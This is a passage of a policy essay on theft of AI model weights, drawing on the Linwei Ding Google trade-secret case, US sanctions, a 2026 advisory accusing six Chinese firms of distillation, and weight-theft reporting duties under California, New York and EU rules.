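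The logs could show the day of each upload but not why Ding made it. Investigators of a weight theft would have the same problem. Halden's log might record the exact second of the copying, while the first message offering the weights to a foreign ministry is dated six months later. To prove espionage, prosecutors would need evidence of what the thief intended when copying the weights, or would have to charge a later act, such as handing over the file.

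Ding's lawyers contested even the theft, saying that the files were notes for his own career and were not valuable enough to be trade secrets. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone. The jury nevertheless convicted him after less than three hours, and Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. A theft case can therefore succeed without tracing the stolen files to a recipient, which is encouraging for a company whose weights have been copied to someone's private computer.

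### The sentence

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered more than $189,000 in restitution. Sources disagree on the fine, which is $2,500 in Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

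The sentence was short but exceeded the recommended range of zero to six months. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria thought that range too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss. This works better for stolen money than for copied files. Google still had every document, and nobody had shown that a competitor used one. The low sentencing range suggests that the court found little measurable loss. A thief who took weights might get a longer sentence, because the guidelines allow a court to consider what the stolen information cost to develop, and a developer can document what it spent on a training run.

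The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Whether punishment deters

Other engineers have received longer sentences. Anthony Levandowski, who pleaded guilty to one count of stealing secrets from Google's self-driving car programme, was sentenced to 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Chenguang Gong, who transferred more than 3,600 files from a Californian company, received 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His files concerned the detection of nuclear missile launches,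 so his sentence may differ from Ding's more because of their subject than because of the copying itself.

We can't tell from three criminal sentences how many people decided against stealing. Ding's messages are a little more informative. In late 2023 he wrote to an employee, "I won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time now." He evidently knew that he risked punishment, but he had already copied the files. He may also have thought detection unlikely, and he did go undetected for a year and a half.

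This weakens the optimists' argument about Google's logs, which employees could assume nobody was reading. It is a weaker objection when a company questions staff about unexplained reads within a day, because an engineer who expects to be questioned has a reason to stop after the first file. Similarly, Halden should tell its licensees that each copy carries a different watermark, while keeping the marks themselves secret, because a watermark can't deter a leaker who has never heard of it, even if it can identify them afterwards.

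### When the thief is beyond reach

Ding stood trial partly because Google contacted the FBI before he left the country. He had returned to California in late December 2023 with a one-way ticket back to Beijing for 7 January. Google contacted the FBI on 5 January, and agents searched his house the next day. Had Google done so ten days later, investigators would have had the same logs, but Ding would have been in China and the United States would have been unlikely to get him back.

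Companies abroad can be harder still to punish. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, over DuPont's method of making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* says the dismissal was "with prejudice", so prosecutors cannot bring the charges again. In 2014 an American jury had convicted Walter Liew, the California businessman who sold the secrets.

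Governments can also impose sanctions without a trial. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* presents sanctions as a possible response to thieves overseas, against whom lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate. The power comes from the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the Act's first use, in February 2026, when the State Department sanctioned a Russian national, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two companies.

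On 19 October 2026 the department used it against Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" on or after 5 January 2023. Ding began copying in May 2022, and most of a year's uploads came before that date, so the outcome again depended on records showing when each act took place.

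MiraclePlus is accused of giving Zhisuan money in return for a stake. It denies investing and says it received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus 7% of his company. The denial and the agreement could both be true if the money never arrived. A court would have heard witnesses on this before imposing a penalty, but MiraclePlus has to argue its case after being sanctioned.

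Sanctions can freeze assets in the United States and restrict banking, so they hurt an investor with international business far more than a small company that operates only in China. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures", the Associated Press reports. Sanctions also don't remove stolen files, so if Zhisuan had taken weights, it could have continued to run them.

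### Six companies named for distillation

Governments can also name a culprit without bringing a case, as three American security agencies did in September 2026 when they issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation. Distillation uses a model's answers without copying its weights, but the advisory is still a useful test of what such an accusation can achieve.

The accusations are fairly specific. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory lists the American models each company targeted. According to Help Net Security, Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning, and Moonshot AI allegedly used American models to improve the software engineering and mathematics of its Kimi models. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million,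 saying it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

An outsider would need the account records to check these claims. American AI companies hold many of those records, and these companies compete with the six accused. It is hardest to check who was behind each account. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies bought access through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and through services that automatically hide users' details. The agencies may have intelligence that connects the accounts to the companies, but usage records alone would often identify only an intermediary.

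They are more cautious about the Chinese government, saying that the campaigns took place "Likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. The ruling in Ding's case shows how much such a difference can matter when a court has to apply a statute.

Which law the companies broke is also debatable. The agencies say the companies violated terms of use, but that contract is with whoever opened the account, possibly a reseller. Trade secret law expressly permits reverse engineering, and a company could plausibly argue that this includes learning from answers it paid for. The American developers could reply, also plausibly, that getting access under a false identity is misrepresentation, which the same law treats as improper.

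The advisory imposes no penalty, and the October sanctions did not include any of the six companies. The advisory instead proposes measures for AI companies to carry out. They can verify customers' identities more strictly, vary the model's answers, show less of its reasoning, or move suspected accounts to a weaker model without telling the customers. These measures can make distillation less profitable even if nobody identifies the culprit. But a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers without knowing why, and would have no judge to appeal to.

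### What custodians must report

Sceptics want duties that apply before anyone has caught a thief. Three sets of rules require AI developers to report some incidents involving weights. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models dates from July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds developers either way.

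| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury | Closely follows California's definition | A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same | Those that pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
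| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after learning of the incident or having good reason to believe it happened | Five days after learning that the model was involved |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
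| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None under the code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Suppose Halden discovers that a thief has copied its best model. Under this definition, it has nothing to report in California unless the theft causes death or injury. If the thief uses the model a year later in an attack that kills someone, the duty to report arises only then, when a warning can no longer prevent the harm. Halden would also have to know that the attacker used its model, which it might learn only from a lineage test.

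The bill New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 was broader, covering theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened yet. The amended law appears to have adopted California's condition instead. It gives developers less time than California does, but probably covers the same small set of incidents.

Under the EU code, Halden would have to report by 6 March. The code explicitly treats exfiltration as serious enough to report, and the deadline applies whether or not anyone is injured. Halden might still dispute the duty, because any fine would be imposed under the AI Act, which defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

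California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous summaries, so the hospital that uses Halden's model might never learn of the theft.

All three deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. A company that keeps poor logs may never discover a theft and so never have to report one, which means monitoring weights closely brings more legal duties. Google held records of Ding's uploads for more than a year before it understood them, and a 15-day deadline would have made no difference until then.

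Duties to prevent theft can correct some of this. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, and the state can penalise a company that breaks those commitments. An investigator could then act against Halden for leaving a server unguarded, whoever the thief was and wherever he lives. The EU code is more specific, calling for a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights and an alert when someone copies them to a device the company does not manage.
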